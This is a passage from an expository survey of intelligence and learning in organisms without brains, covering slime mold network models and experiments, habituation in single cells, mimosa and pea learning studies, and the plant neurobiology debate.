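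This success depends on an assumption about how strongly flow widens a tube. Tero and colleagues also tried replacing $|Q|$ in the second equation with $|Q|^{\mu}$. If $\mu$ is less than 1, both tubes survive. If it is greater than 1, only one survives, but it may be the longer one. With $\mu = 2$ and the same two lengths, the long tube survives if it starts with more than four times the conductivity of the short one. Only $\mu = 1$ always selects the shorter tube, and it does so slowly. The biological evidence that flow widens tubes was only qualitative, so it didn't show which version was right. Tero and colleagues thought an S-shaped response was more realistic, since real tubes have a maximum width.

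### What the convergence proof covers

Simulations can test only some networks, but Bonifaci and colleagues proved that the version with $\mu = 1$ leads to the shortest path in every network, for any starting tube widths above zero. If several paths tie for shortest, all the flow ends up on those paths. Earlier mathematicians had argued for this only in networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without any tubes crossing, with both pieces of food bordering the same region.

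The proof uses a quantity that keeps falling until the network stops changing. Its main part is the sum of each tube's length times its conductivity, divided by the capacity of the network's tightest bottleneck. This ratio is roughly the amount of tube the cell maintains for each unit of flow the network can carry. In the example above, the ratio starts at 1.5, falls to 1.23 at time 2, and approaches 1, the length of the shorter tube. Bonifaci and colleagues found the full expression by studying parallel tubes, running many simulations, and guessing.

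The theorem applies to the equations, which a living slime mold follows only approximately. The equations hold the total flow constant, whereas a real cell pumps fluid back and forth and grows as it feeds. *A minimal model of cognition based on oscillatory and current-based reinforcement processes* (Gyllingberg, Tian and Sumpter, 2025) adds pulsing and lets the amount of material vary. The model still finds efficient connections, but only if the pulses at different places are sufficiently out of step.

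The tubes also differ from a thermostat in that their feedback is positive rather than negative, since a wide tube gets more flow and so becomes wider still. At least in the model, no part of the cell stores a target length or compares one route with another. If finding a short path is the slime mold's goal, it must be because of what the path does for the cell, since nothing in the mechanism corresponds to a thermostat's dial.

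### The Tokyo railway

In *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*, Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010) gave the slime mold a problem that requires a compromise, unlike a maze, which has a right answer. They arranged 36 pieces of food like the cities around Tokyo and placed a small plasmodium at Tokyo's position. It spread over most of the available land and then thinned out, leaving a network of tubes connecting the food. In some runs, they used bright light, which slime molds avoid, to represent mountains, lakes and the sea.

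A good transport network should be cheap to build, allow short journeys, and keep working when a link fails. These aims conflict, since extra links shorten journeys and provide alternative routes but cost more. Tero and colleagues used a minimum spanning tree as a baseline for comparing the slime mold with the actual railway. This is the shortest set of direct links that connects all the cities, and it has no spare links.

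| Measure | Railway | Slime mold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: total length, as a multiple of the tree's | 1.8 | 1.75 on average |
| Efficiency: average distance between cities, as a multiple of the tree's | 0.85 | 0.85 on average |
| Fault tolerance: chance that one broken link cuts off part of the network | 4% | 14% with light, 20% without |

The slime mold's networks and the railway were nearly equal in total length and efficiency, though the slime mold's networks varied considerably from run to run. Tero and colleagues call the railway's advantage in fault tolerance marginal, but a broken link was 3.5 to 5 times as likely to cut off part of the slime mold's network as part of the railway. They also acknowledge that most transport networks grew up without clear overall design principles, so matching the railway is impressive but doesn't show that the slime mold found the best compromise.

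They then adapted the tube model to many pieces of food by repeatedly picking two at random and sending fluid from one to the other. With suitable settings, the simulated network was as efficient as the railway and had more fault tolerance relative to its total length than either the railway or the slime mold. The researchers chose those settings, whereas the cell relied on what it had evolved. But if a few equations can do the job this well, the slime mold's success isn't strong evidence of anything more complicated inside the cell.

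### Food, light and the wrong kind of meal

In some experiments, the shortest path was not the best one for the slime mold. Nakagaki, Iima and colleagues (2007), in *Minimum-risk path finding by an adaptive amoebal network*, put food at opposite corners of a small rectangle and lit part of it. Light harms the cell by producing reactive oxygen inside it. The tube connecting the food took a longer route, but less of it lay in the light. Averaged over about ten runs, its path followed two straight lines that met at the edge of the lit area, and bent more sharply in brighter light.

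To test whether this was a good compromise, the researchers estimated the risk per centimeter from how much faster a slime mold withdrew from a lit area than from a dark one. The path with the lowest total risk matched the average tube well in strong light and less well in weak light. A model in which tubes wasted away faster in the light produced the same kind of path. The paper also compares this path to that of a ray of light, which bends in much the same way when it passes from air into glass and isn't considered intelligent for doing so.

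The slime mold can also weigh the danger of bright light against the quality of food. Reid reports that it normally prefers poor food in the dark to better food in bright light, but chooses the lit food if it is at least five times as concentrated. In another experiment, biologists offered it 11 foods, none of which had the proportion of protein to carbohydrate that suits it best. It spread itself over several foods so that the combination came close to that proportion. Moving toward the strongest attractant would not have produced this result. The cell seems to regulate its diet, somewhat as a thermostat regulates temperature.

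### A harder maze that changes

*Solving the Towers of Hanoi* (Reid and Beekman, 2013) used a much harder maze, based on a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. The maze had over 32,000 routes. According to Reid and Latty (2016), only two of them were as short as possible. The slime molds sometimes found a shortest route, but most of their solutions were longer than necessary. After Reid and Beekman cut the main connecting path and opened a new one elsewhere in the maze, every slime mold built a network containing a shortest route.

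The convergence theorem also covers this maze, so if the cells had followed the equations with $\mu = 1$ for long enough, they would all have found a shortest route the first time. The cells that made mistakes either stopped changing too soon or have tubes that respond to flow in one of the ways that let an early advantage decide the outcome.

It is less clear why they did better afterwards. The cells often withdrew from the maze completely and grew through it again, so the change may have let them start over after a poor first attempt. Reid suggests that they may also have avoided the slime they had left behind. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) showed in a simpler setting that this slime acts as an external record of where a cell has been. Ant colonies given the same maze were more accurate at first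 but less able to adjust when it changed. Reid and Beekman suspect that ants rely on stronger positive feedback.

### The two-armed bandit

Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave slime molds a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing two slot machines has to decide how long to try both before settling on the one that seems to pay better. Psychologists and biologists have also given versions of this problem to people, pigeons, fish and bumblebees.

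The researchers placed each slime mold between two strips of agar, each with 31 blocks a millimeter long. Some blocks contained oats and the others were blank. The cell could grow along both strips, and the researchers counted the strip whose end it reached first as its choice. When the strips were equally good, the cells explored them equally. When one had eight blocks of food and the other four, evenly spaced, the cells typically explored about seven blocks of each strip and then advanced rapidly along the better one. A large majority chose correctly. Most also chose correctly when the strips differed in the strength of the food rather than the number of blocks containing it, and when the food was in random positions, even though the first few blocks then often made the worse strip look better.

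The researchers compared the cells' movements with ten possible rules. The simplest was to keep going in the same direction. The most demanding was the Gittins index, a calculation that gives the best possible choices in certain bandit problems by taking into account the value of what the player might learn. A rule of intermediate difficulty fitted best:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{A_R}{A_L + A_R}$$

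$A_R$ is the number of food blocks the cell has found on the right, plus one, and $A_L$ is the same for the left. A cell that has found three on the right and one on the left therefore has a 4/6 (about 67%) probability of advancing on the right next. The rule performs nearly as well as the best possible one. A rule in which the cell simply moves toward food in the next block fitted the cells' behavior poorly, so they were not just following a smell.

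The bandit experiment is better evidence of intelligence than the original maze, because the cell's behavior depended on what it had found earlier and the first food it met didn't determine its choice. But the best of the ten rules may still not be the one the cell follows. The cell also doesn't need to count to behave this way, because its body may still be lying on the food it has found, and each piece of food could keep drawing fluid toward that side. Reid and colleagues note that local reinforcement could carry out the rule without any central calculation. They tested each cell only once and attribute the efficiency of its strategy to evolution rather than to individual experience.

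### The decoy

When people are undecided between two options, such as a soup and a salad, adding a worse soup to the menu often sways them. Honeybees and some birds are also swayed by inferior options. Economists call this irrational because an option that nobody wants shouldn't change the relative value of the other two.

The biologists Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found the same effect in slime molds. As Reid describes the experiment, the options differed in food concentration and light brightness. The slime molds had no preference between the first two, but adding a third, inferior option created one. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that starved slime molds chose one of the original options much more often than before, and infers that they judge foods by comparison instead of giving each a fixed value.

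Different mechanisms can produce the same mistake, so slime molds need not think somewhat as people do to make the mistake people make. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, look for the cause in positive feedback, which can turn a small early difference into a decision. In nature, the effect may not be a mistake. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows mathematically that an animal gathering food as fast as possible can make such choices, because its current options are a clue to what will be available soon. A poor third food might indicate, for example, that better food is scarce in the area. This may or may not explain the slime mold's behavior.

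### Mazes solved without anything alive

Slime molds are not the only brainless things that find their way through mazes. Adamatzky surveys laboratory devices that do it with electricity, fluids and chemicals:

- In one, the corridors are copper tracks on a circuit board about 10 centimeters across. A current between the entrance and the exit warms the shortest path by about 10 °C, and an infrared camera shows it as a bright line.
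- Another has tiny channels filled with a thick liquid. When the experimenters pump in a thinner, colored liquid, it takes the shortest path to the outlet and marks it in about half a minute.
- In a third, a block soaked in acid sits at the exit of a maze filled with an alkaline solution. The acid spreads through the corridors and creates differences in surface tension, which pull an oily droplet along the shortest path to the block.

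Adamatzky suspects that all such devices carry out a procedure that C. Y. Lee published in 1961. The procedure labels the squares next to the exit 1, their unlabeled neighbors 2, and so on until every square has a number. Anyone who then starts at the entrance and always steps to a lower number will reach the exit by a shortest path. In the droplet's maze, the spreading acid provides the labels that the droplet follows. Adamatzky groups the slime mold that fills a maze with the electric current and the colored liquid, and the one that grows toward distant food with the droplet.

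In *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*, Nakagaki and Yamada note that a chemical reaction that spreads in waves across a dish may also be able to navigate a maze. If so, solving a maze isn't enough to make something intelligent, unless one is willing to call the reaction intelligent too.

Some nonliving systems change as they find a path, as a slime mold does. As the colored liquid replaces the thick liquid along the shortest path, it lowers the resistance there and speeds up the flow, much as flow widens a slime mold's tube. Memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them, can also form networks that find paths. Copper wires don't change in this way. Two wires with resistances of 1 and 2 divide a current 0.67 to 0.33, exactly as the two tubes divide the fluid at the start, but the wires' split never changes. Even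 so, the copper maze can adjust when someone blocks one of its tracks. The current switches to the remaining routes almost at once, whereas a slime mold takes hours to adjust to a changed maze.

The slime mold's range of abilities is a more promising difference. The same cell connects scattered food, bends its tubes away from light, balances its diet and picks the richer of two strips, and such versatility counts toward intelligence under Legg and Hutter's definition. No device in the survey does all of these things. But these abilities are all parts of finding food, and versions of the tube model reproduce the maze solution, the railway network and the bending away from light, so the cell's abilities are somewhat less varied than the tasks.

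The slime mold also has something at stake. An experimenter supplies the voltage to the copper maze, decides that the hot line is an answer, and is the only one who benefits from it. The slime mold pumps its own fluid and lives on the food that its tubes connect. This gives a reason to call the goal its own, which was difficult to do with the thermostat, although it doesn't make the slime mold any better at mazes.

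Finally, slime molds and oily droplets may differ in whether their past affects how they move. A droplet responds to the surface tension around it now, so an identical droplet in the same place would move the same way whatever route it had taken. In the bandit experiment, the slime mold's next move depended on how much food it had already found on each side. If that dependence comes only from food still touching the cell, the difference from the droplet is small. The difference would be much larger if a slime mold responded differently to a stimulus because of earlier encounters with it, which habituation experiments are designed to test.

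## Learning experiments on slime molds, single cells and plants

A system that learns changes how it responds to the same stimulus because of what has happened to it. An ordinary thermostat does not, so Pei Wang's definition of intelligence excludes it. If slime molds or plants can learn, they meet a requirement that the thermostat does not.

Most of the experiments look for habituation, a learned decline in response to a repeated stimulus. People who move next to a railway, for instance, stop noticing the trains. But an organism may also respond less because it is tired or because the treatment has damaged it. To rule out fatigue, experimenters can present a different stimulus that calls for the same movement, since a tired organism should respond weakly to that too. To rule out lasting damage, they can stop the stimulus for a while and see whether the response returns. Whoever scores the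 responses should not know which individuals were trained, because someone who expects a leaf to be half closed can easily see it that way. Other laboratories should also be able to get the same result.

Habituation involves only one stimulus. In associative learning, an organism connects two, as Pavlov's dogs did when they salivated at a sound that had come before food. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) reports that biologists argued in the early twentieth century over whether single cells can learn, and that most came to accept habituation in single cells but not associative learning.

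### Bitter bridges

Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, had 410 slime molds cross a 13-millimeter agar bridge once a day to reach food. The bridge was plain for 200 of them, contained quinine for 140 and contained caffeine for 70. Slime molds avoid both of these bitter substances, but the concentrations were too low to harm them.

On the first day, slime molds with a plain bridge took about an hour to enter it and another hour to cross. Those with a quinine bridge took two and a half hours to enter and four to cross, and they crossed in a thin strand that touched little of the surface. Those with a caffeine bridge took almost five hours to enter but then crossed at normal speed. Both groups became less reluctant each day, and the quinine group eventually crossed about twice as fast as on the first day.

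On the sixth day, the researchers swapped the repellents for some of the cells. Cells used to quinine reacted to caffeine like untrained cells, and vice versa, so they weren't simply tired. After two days of plain bridges, the aversion to quinine returned completely and the aversion to caffeine partly.

These controls are good, but they don't rule out that the cell's quinine detectors had become less sensitive while its caffeine detectors had not. Boisseau and colleagues suspect that the change happens at the detectors. Their methods section doesn't mention blind scoring, but they took the crossing times from photographs, which leaves less room for wishful judgment than scoring a posture would.

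A laboratory in Tokyo has repeated the main result. Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, ran eight sets of experiments with a weaker quinine solution, and their slime molds also spread more widely over the bitter bridge as the days passed. They did not swap repellents or include a recovery period, so their results support the decline in aversion but do not repeat the controls.

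### Fusing trained and untrained cells

Two slime molds of the same strain can merge into a single cell when they touch. In *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) trained slime molds to cross salty bridges, let them merge with untrained ones, and gave the merged cells a salty bridge to food. Merged cells with at least one trained member crossed faster than those with none, and having more than one trained member made only a small difference. The strand that reached the food first came from an untrained member 72% of the time.

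In another test, the researchers let pairs merge and then separated them with a spatula. The untrained partner still avoided salt after an hour together, but after three hours it tolerated salt as well as its trained partner did.

Vogel and Dussutour describe this as one slime mold passing a learned behavior to another. Reid objects that fusion leaves only one slime mold, with mixed contents, so there is no separate recipient. The experiment with separated pairs partly addresses this objection because it ends with two individuals, one of which has never crossed a salty bridge. But the untrained partner may have gained its tolerance just by taking a share of their common fluid, rather than by being taught.

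### Is the salt itself the memory?

If the fluid carries the memory, salt is the obvious candidate for the substance that stores it. Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, fed slime molds salted food for six days. The cells lost their aversion to salt and contained about ten times as much sodium as untrained cells. The more sodium they contained, the less they avoided salt. When they went back to plain food, they lost most of the sodium within three days, about the time habituation takes to wear off.

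The effect also survived dormancy. A slime mold that dries out becomes a hard crust, which water can revive. A month after drying, 94 of 100 samples from trained slime molds crossed a salty bridge within a day, compared with 54 of 98 from untrained ones. The trained crusts still contained extra sodium.

In their most direct test, Boussard and colleagues put drops of salt water on untrained slime molds and waited two hours for the cells to absorb them. In a salty dish, these cells were as slow to start exploring as cells that had absorbed plain water, but once they started, they spread faster. Absorbed salt therefore reproduces part of the effect of training. One possible reason is that salt outside the cell changes the voltage across its membrane, which slows the cell, and salt inside may restore that voltage.

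If stored salt is the whole explanation, a habituated slime mold resembles a brick wall that stays warm at night after a day in the sun. The wall's past affects its present, but hardly anyone would say that it has learned. A defender of slime mold learning can answer that animal memories are physical changes too, and that stored salt is no less a memory than a changed connection between neurons. That seems right about memory, but if salt cancels its own effect through ordinary chemistry, the cell needs no special means of recording the past or using that record.

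Yoneoka and Takamatsu noticed that the tubes of their quinine-trained slime molds changed from a branching tree to a mesh. They cut some of these networks into three parts and let the wounds heal, after which the slime molds behaved less like habituated ones. To control for the effects of injury, they also cut slime molds that had crossed only plain bridges. Cutting the tubes doesn't remove the quinine, so habituation seems to depend on the layout of the network as well as on stored chemicals.

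A later experiment with salt had the opposite result. Smith-Ferguson, Burnham and Beekman (2021), in *Experience shapes future foraging decisions in a brainless organism*, repeatedly let slime molds choose whether to put up with light, salt or lavender in return for better food. Those exposed to salt became more averse to it, which biologists call sensitization. Those exposed to light became more willing to accept it, and exposure to lavender had no effect.

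Reid reports a suggestion that more salt may have built up in these slime molds because they were exposed to it repeatedly, whereas those of Boussard and colleagues had one long exposure. This can't fully explain the difference, since Vogel and Dussutour also exposed their slime molds repeatedly, once a day, and found habituation. Experience with salt changes how slime molds respond to it, but nobody has established what determines the direction of the change.

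### Anticipation and slime trails

Anticipating an event seems more demanding than habituation, because the organism responds to something that hasn't happened yet. In 2008, Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime molds to short spells of cold, dry air, which slows them down. According to Reid, after three spells at regular intervals, such as an hour, the slime molds slowed down when the fourth was due, even though the air hadn't changed. They then returned to normal, but a single cold spell as much as six hours later could bring the anticipation back.

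Slime molds pulse constantly, and Reid thinks it possible that they use this pulsing as a clock, but says that nobody has tested this. If a slime mold contains many rhythms of different lengths, regular cold spells could bring the rhythms that match their timing into step. These would stay in step for a beat or two after the cold spells stopped, as a swing keeps moving after the last push.

*Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same ability in a much smaller cell that has no rhythmic contractions. The researchers gave 21 amoebas four flashes of blue light each, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness between flashes. The light sharply slows the flow of fluid inside the cell. When a fifth flash was due but didn't come, the flow slowed by about 30%. It did not slow significantly when the sixth and seventh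 were due.

In 19 of the 21 amoebas, the flow dropped by more than 20% at some point during the first missing flash. But five amoebas had a drop that large in one stretch before the experiment's first flash, and eight did in another, so some of the 19 probably slowed by chance. The researchers say they could not score the cells blind, and they had no comparison group that received flashes at unpredictable times. The result is interesting, particularly because it doesn't fit an explanation based on rhythmic contractions, but it needs repeating.

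Slime molds also leave trails of slime that they tend to avoid, and these trails serve as an external memory. To test whether the trails help them navigate, experimenters coated entire dishes with slime, so that a slime mold's own trail no longer stood out. Reid reports that these slime molds were much less efficient at getting out of a U-shaped trap between them and their food. In later experiments, trails also helped in open and simple mazes. They didn't help in a maze with long dead ends, because a slime mold that took a wrong turn couldn't quickly go back over its own slime. The trail is a memory, but it isn't evidence of learning, because the slime mold responds to slime the same way at the end of the experiment as at the beginning.

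In *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*, Kippenberger, Pipa and colleagues (2023) tested whether slime molds could learn a route by changing which way they turn. Each slime mold met five forks in a row, with an oat flake on the left at each of the first four. In 50 runs, the slime molds went left 79% of the time at the second and third forks and 71% at the fourth. At the fifth, which had no oat flake, they went left 41% of the time, not significantly different from chance. Kippenberger and colleagues suggest that the slime molds learned quickly and then lost interest, perhaps because they were full. A simpler explanation is that they were following chemicals from the oats.

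### A model of habituation

Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, show how little a slime mold would need in order to habituate to quinine. Their model divides it into a front, which touches the bridge, and a rear. Pressure in the rear pushes the tip forward, and pressure in the front pushes it back:

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = \gamma\,(p_r - p_f)$$

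$$\frac{dp_f}{dt} = d\,(p_r - p_f) + g_f - a_f\,p_f$$

$$\frac{dp_r}{dt} = r\,d\,(p_f - p_r) + g_r - a_r\,p_r$$

- $\ell$ is the position of the tip, and $\gamma$ converts a pressure difference into a speed.
- $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the pressures in the front and rear. The model assumes that each is proportional to the amount of a chemical that makes the cell contract.
- $d$ is how readily this chemical spreads between front and rear, and $r$ is the front's volume divided by the rear's.
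- $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the rates at which the cell produces the chemical.
- $a_f$ and $a_r$ are the rates at which the chemical breaks down. Quinine increases both $g_f$ and $a_f$.

When the front meets quinine, its pressure rises, the tip slows down, and some of the chemical spreads to the rear. Once the quinine is gone, the difference between the front and rear pressures soon returns to normal. With the values that best fit the experiments, any remaining disturbance in that difference halves every 1.3 hours, but the overall pressure takes about 31 hours to fall halfway back to normal. The next day, the slime mold therefore moves at its usual speed on plain agar, while both pressures are still high.

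This leftover pressure is the memory. Quinine speeds up the breakdown of the chemical in the front, and the more chemical there is, the more breaks down. In a slime mold that starts the day with high pressure, this breakdown offsets more of the new production, so quinine slows the tip less. After two days of bridges without quinine, the slime mold has lost most of the extra pressure and avoids quinine again.

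The model reproduces the quinine crossing times from the 2016 experiment with a typical error of about 55 minutes. It has seven adjustable values, so a good fit doesn't show that real slime molds work this way. It also includes only one repellent. If caffeine affected the front the same way as quinine, slime molds trained on one should tolerate the other, but Boisseau and colleagues found they don't.

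### Stentor and human cells

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism about a millimeter long. It contracts when jolted, but stops contracting after repeated jolts. The biologist David Wood reported in 1973 that cells that had stopped responding to taps still responded to light, so the change was specific to the stimulus. Several laboratories have studied the effect since, and it is probably the best-established case of learning in a single cell.

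Animals usually need to make new proteins to form lasting memories. But Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, found that *Stentor* habituated faster when two drugs impaired its protein production. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, attributes the memory to the tagging of existing proteins and suggests that the drugs may have freed energy for it. *No Brain Required* (2026), published by the researchers' own university, UCSF, compares the molecules involved to those in human neurons and suggests that learning may be a fundamental feature of life. Nearly all cells control their proteins by adding and removing chemical tags, so the similarity to neurons is less surprising than it sounds.

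Evidence that single cells can learn by association is much weaker. In the 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into dishes of paramecia, which eat bacteria. Afterwards, more paramecia gathered on a clean wire. Critics suspected the paramecia were responding to bacteria left in the water. Gershman and colleagues think Gelber's work deserves another look. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes a later experiment in which single-celled organisms apparently learned to connect a tone with an electric shock and remembered the connection for at least a day. The article also reports that other experiments with shocks or heat failed.

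In 2026, Refractor, a science news site, reported a Harvard experiment that found associative learning in *Stentor*. Samuel Gershman told the site he was surprised because there was no earlier evidence of it in *Stentor* and the evidence from other single cells was controversial. It therefore matters whether another laboratory can repeat the result. The only published claim of associative learning in slime molds involved cold places where the experimenters had put food. Reid thinks there are simpler explanations, such as habituation to the cold.

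In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin and colleagues (2024) tested whether non-neural cells show the spacing effect, in which people learn more from several short study sessions than from one long one. They grew human cells, including kidney cells, with an added gene that makes them glow when a molecular switch involved in memory turns on. Four three-minute pulses of a chemical, ten minutes apart, produced a stronger glow a day later than a single twelve-minute pulse. The difference disappeared when the researchers blocked either of two proteins that animals use to form memories.

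This experiment shows that a cell that isn't part of a brain can be sensitive to the timing of its past stimulation. It doesn't show that the cell learned to do anything, because the glow came from a gene the researchers had added and none of the cell's own behavior improved.

### Mimosa plants that stop folding

*Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when something disturbs it. *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower in environments where it matters* (2014), by the biologist Monica Gagliano and her colleagues, reports an experiment with 56 potted mimosas. The researchers repeatedly dropped plants from a height of 15 centimeters, in sessions of 60 drops. Some began to reopen their leaves after only four to six drops, and by the end the drops no longer made them fold. When the researchers shook the plants instead, the leaves folded again. The effect was stronger in plants grown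 in dim light, where folding wastes scarce light needed for energy, and it was still present after 28 days without drops.

The usual objection is that the plants were fatigued. A mimosa folds its leaves by moving water out of cells at their base and needs minutes to recover, so it may be unable to keep responding when it is dropped repeatedly in quick succession. The shaking test was supposed to rule this out, but even a fatigued leaf might respond to shaking if it is a stronger stimulus than dropping. The psychologist Robert Biegler argued in 2018 that the evidence for habituation was insufficient, and Gagliano's group disagreed.

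Swapping the stimuli, as in the quinine and caffeine experiment, would be more convincing. Some plants would get repeated drops and then a shake, and others repeated shakes and then a drop. If each group ignored only the familiar stimulus, neither fatigue nor the strength of the shake could explain the result. Fatigue also can't explain an effect that lasts 28 days. However, plants grow differently after repeated mechanical stress, and this might make them less responsive.

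### Peas and fans

In *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano and colleagues made the bolder claim that pea seedlings can learn to associate a fan with light. They grew the seedlings in Y-shaped mazes, where each shoot had to enter one of two arms. For three days, a fan blew before and during periods of blue light, which peas grow toward. The fan and the light were always in the same arm for one group and in opposite arms for another. The researchers then turned on the fan without the light, placing it so that a plant that had learned the connection would grow away from the arm where the light had last shone.

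Without a fan, every seedling grew toward the last light. With the fan, 62% of the same-arm group and 69% of the opposite-arm group grew where the fan signaled that light would appear. Both percentages are well above the zero expected if the seedlings had kept growing toward the last light, but the fan might have produced about 50% merely by disrupting that normal growth. The groups contained at most a few dozen seedlings, too few to distinguish 62% from 50% with any confidence.

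In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and blind scoring, and found no effect of the fan. Gagliano and colleagues replied that the protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning, in part because Markel's seedlings did not grow reliably toward the light. A plant can't learn that a fan predicts light if the light has no effect on it.

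That is a reasonable criticism of the replication, but it doesn't strengthen the original result. It also raises the question of why light steered every untrained seedling in one laboratory but not in the other. Until another group finds both the response to light and the effect of the fan, it is safer not to count peas as learning by association.

### Memory and intelligence

The evidence for habituation in *Stentor* and slime molds is solid enough to show that an organism doesn't need neurons to change its behavior through experience. But a very simple mechanism can produce habituation. *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* (2025) describes a model without biological details, in which each stimulus adds to a slow store that suppresses the response. The model reproduces recovery and several other features of habituation. *Engineering Basal Cognition*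 (2026) presents minimal genetic circuits for habituation and sensitization.

An engineer could build a doorbell that habituates in much the same way, ringing more quietly with each press and recovering overnight. If it had two buttons and a separate memory for each, it would even pass the test of stimulus specificity. Anyone who calls slime molds intelligent only because they habituate would have to call this doorbell intelligent too.

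The doorbell stores information about its past, but it can use that information only to respond less to whatever keeps happening. Associative learning is more flexible. A pea that learned to grow toward a fan would have acquired a connection that its ancestors never encountered. The connection was also arbitrary, since it was reversed for half the plants. Such learning comes closer to what Wang means by using experience to deal with new situations, and it would help an organism in more of the environments that Legg and Hutter's measure covers. So far, the evidence that organisms without neurons can learn associations consists mainly of disputed experiments and the recent *Stentor* result.

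## How biologists and philosophers interpret behavior without brains

Better experiments could settle whether a pea can learn to associate a fan with light, but probably not whether a pea is intelligent. *Intelligence without neurons* notes that nobody disputes that all living things sense and respond to their surroundings. The dispute is over which responses should be called "intelligence" or "cognition".

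### Trewavas and Firn on plants

The botanist Anthony Trewavas made a long case for plant intelligence in 2003. In *Plant intelligence dux*, he recalls his surprise when his laboratory found a way to detect calcium changes inside plant cells. A touch altered the calcium level in less than a tenth of a second, far faster than anything a plant visibly does. Each of eight kinds of stimulus produced its own pattern. When the researchers slightly suppressed the calcium response to some of these stimuli, the plants no longer switched on the genes associated with those stimuli.

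Trewavas defines intelligence as adaptively variable behavior during an individual's lifetime. He took the definition from Stenhouse's 1974 book on animals, which contrasted variable behavior with rigid instinct. "Adaptive" here means that the behavior improves the chance of surviving in the wild. A plant's behavior is mostly growth. Trewavas attributes intelligence both to a zebra that runs from a lion and to an amoeba that eats a dormant microbe but rejects a grain of sand of the same size.

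Sultan's seedlings meet this definition because they grow extra roots in dry soil and larger leaves in shade. The definition also excludes natural selection, which works across generations. But it doesn't require learning, so a plant that responded to shade the same way every time would still qualify. So would human skin, which tans to protect itself from strong sun, though few people would call tanning intelligent.

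The biologist Richard Firn replied in 2004 that a plant is not a unified decision-maker. Its roots, shoots and leaves respond to their own conditions, and Firn thinks it is a mistake to credit the whole plant with a decision that none of them made. The drought experiment shows how hard it is to judge whether the plant acts as a whole. Trewavas describes a response of the whole organism, in which the roots sense the dryness first, take up most of the plant's carbohydrate and leave the shoot with few leaves. But roots that drew in more sugar would starve the shoot whether or not anything in the plant weighed the needs of the roots against those of the shoot.

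*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (Rosciglione, 2026), a review of the debate, contains better evidence of coordination. When an insect damages one leaf, electrical signals can spread through the plant and start chemical defenses in parts the insect hasn't touched. No central organ directs this. Trewavas answers his critics by pointing out that natural selection acts on individual plants, so the plant is an individual in the sense that matters to biology. That makes the plant a unit of survival, which isn't quite what Firn was asking about. Firn's objection would also count against an ant colony, where no ant makes the colony's decisions.

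### "Plant neurobiology" and the 2007 letter

In 2006 researchers proposed a new field called plant neurobiology. According to Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, they pointed out that plants send electrical signals over long distances, make some chemicals that animal neurons use, and move the growth hormone auxin in small sacs, much as neurons move the chemicals they use to signal to each other. *Plant cognition after Darwin* describes the name as deliberately provocative; its inventors thought biologists were censoring themselves.

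In a 2007 letter, Amedeo Alpi and 35 other plant scientists objected that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain, and that the new field rested on superficial analogies. They also pointed out that tiny channels connect neighboring plant cells directly. If electrical changes can pass through these channels, the cells don't need synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical to affect another.

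*Anaesthetics and plants* answers that plant neurobiologists never claimed that plants have true neurons or neuronal synapses, only that plant cells share many features once thought unique to neurons. But some of their language encouraged the misunderstanding. One laboratory used an antibody to show that auxin collects at the ends of cells in root tips, and called those ends "plant synapses". Rorot points out that the researchers started from what neurotransmitters do in the brain, saw a structural resemblance, and inferred that auxin does something similar. Rorot considers such an inference a sketch that can guide research even if it is incomplete or wrong.

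Experiments could test some of these interpretations. *Intelligence without neurons* points out that an electrical pulse is a signal only if the plant uses it to transmit information, since it could be a by-product of something else. Researchers could block the pulse and see whether distant leaves still respond. The result would matter more to whether "neurobiology" is the right name than to whether plants are intelligent, because a plant might solve problems without anything resembling a neuron. It also wouldn't show that plants have experiences. *Debunking a myth* criticizes supporters for often using the same arguments for plant intelligence and plant consciousness, and it treats the two separately.

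### Starting from the simplest organisms

Plant neurobiology later joined basal cognition, a research program that looks for sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in organisms without brains. Pamela Lyon, Fred Keijzer, Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin set it out in 2021. Its method comes from a distinction Lyon drew in 2006, which Sims explains in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. An "anthropogenic" approach starts with human abilities such as reasoning and planning and asks which other creatures have them. A "biogenic" approach starts with what organisms must do to survive and reproduce, and works up from bacteria to people. Lyon thinks a complete account needs both.

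Lyon defines cognition as the mechanisms by which an organism becomes familiar with its surroundings, values things in them, and deals with them to meet its needs. On this view, human thought is one form of cognition among many, just as breathing with lungs is one form of breathing.

Supporters find evidence for this continuity in evolution and in embryos. Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, note that ion channels and electrical synapses are much older than brains. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* adds that every person begins as an egg cell, and that no step in development suddenly turns chemistry into a mind. These are good reasons to study simple organisms, but they don't show that simple organisms already have minds, because something can develop gradually and still be absent at the start,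 as adulthood is in a newborn.

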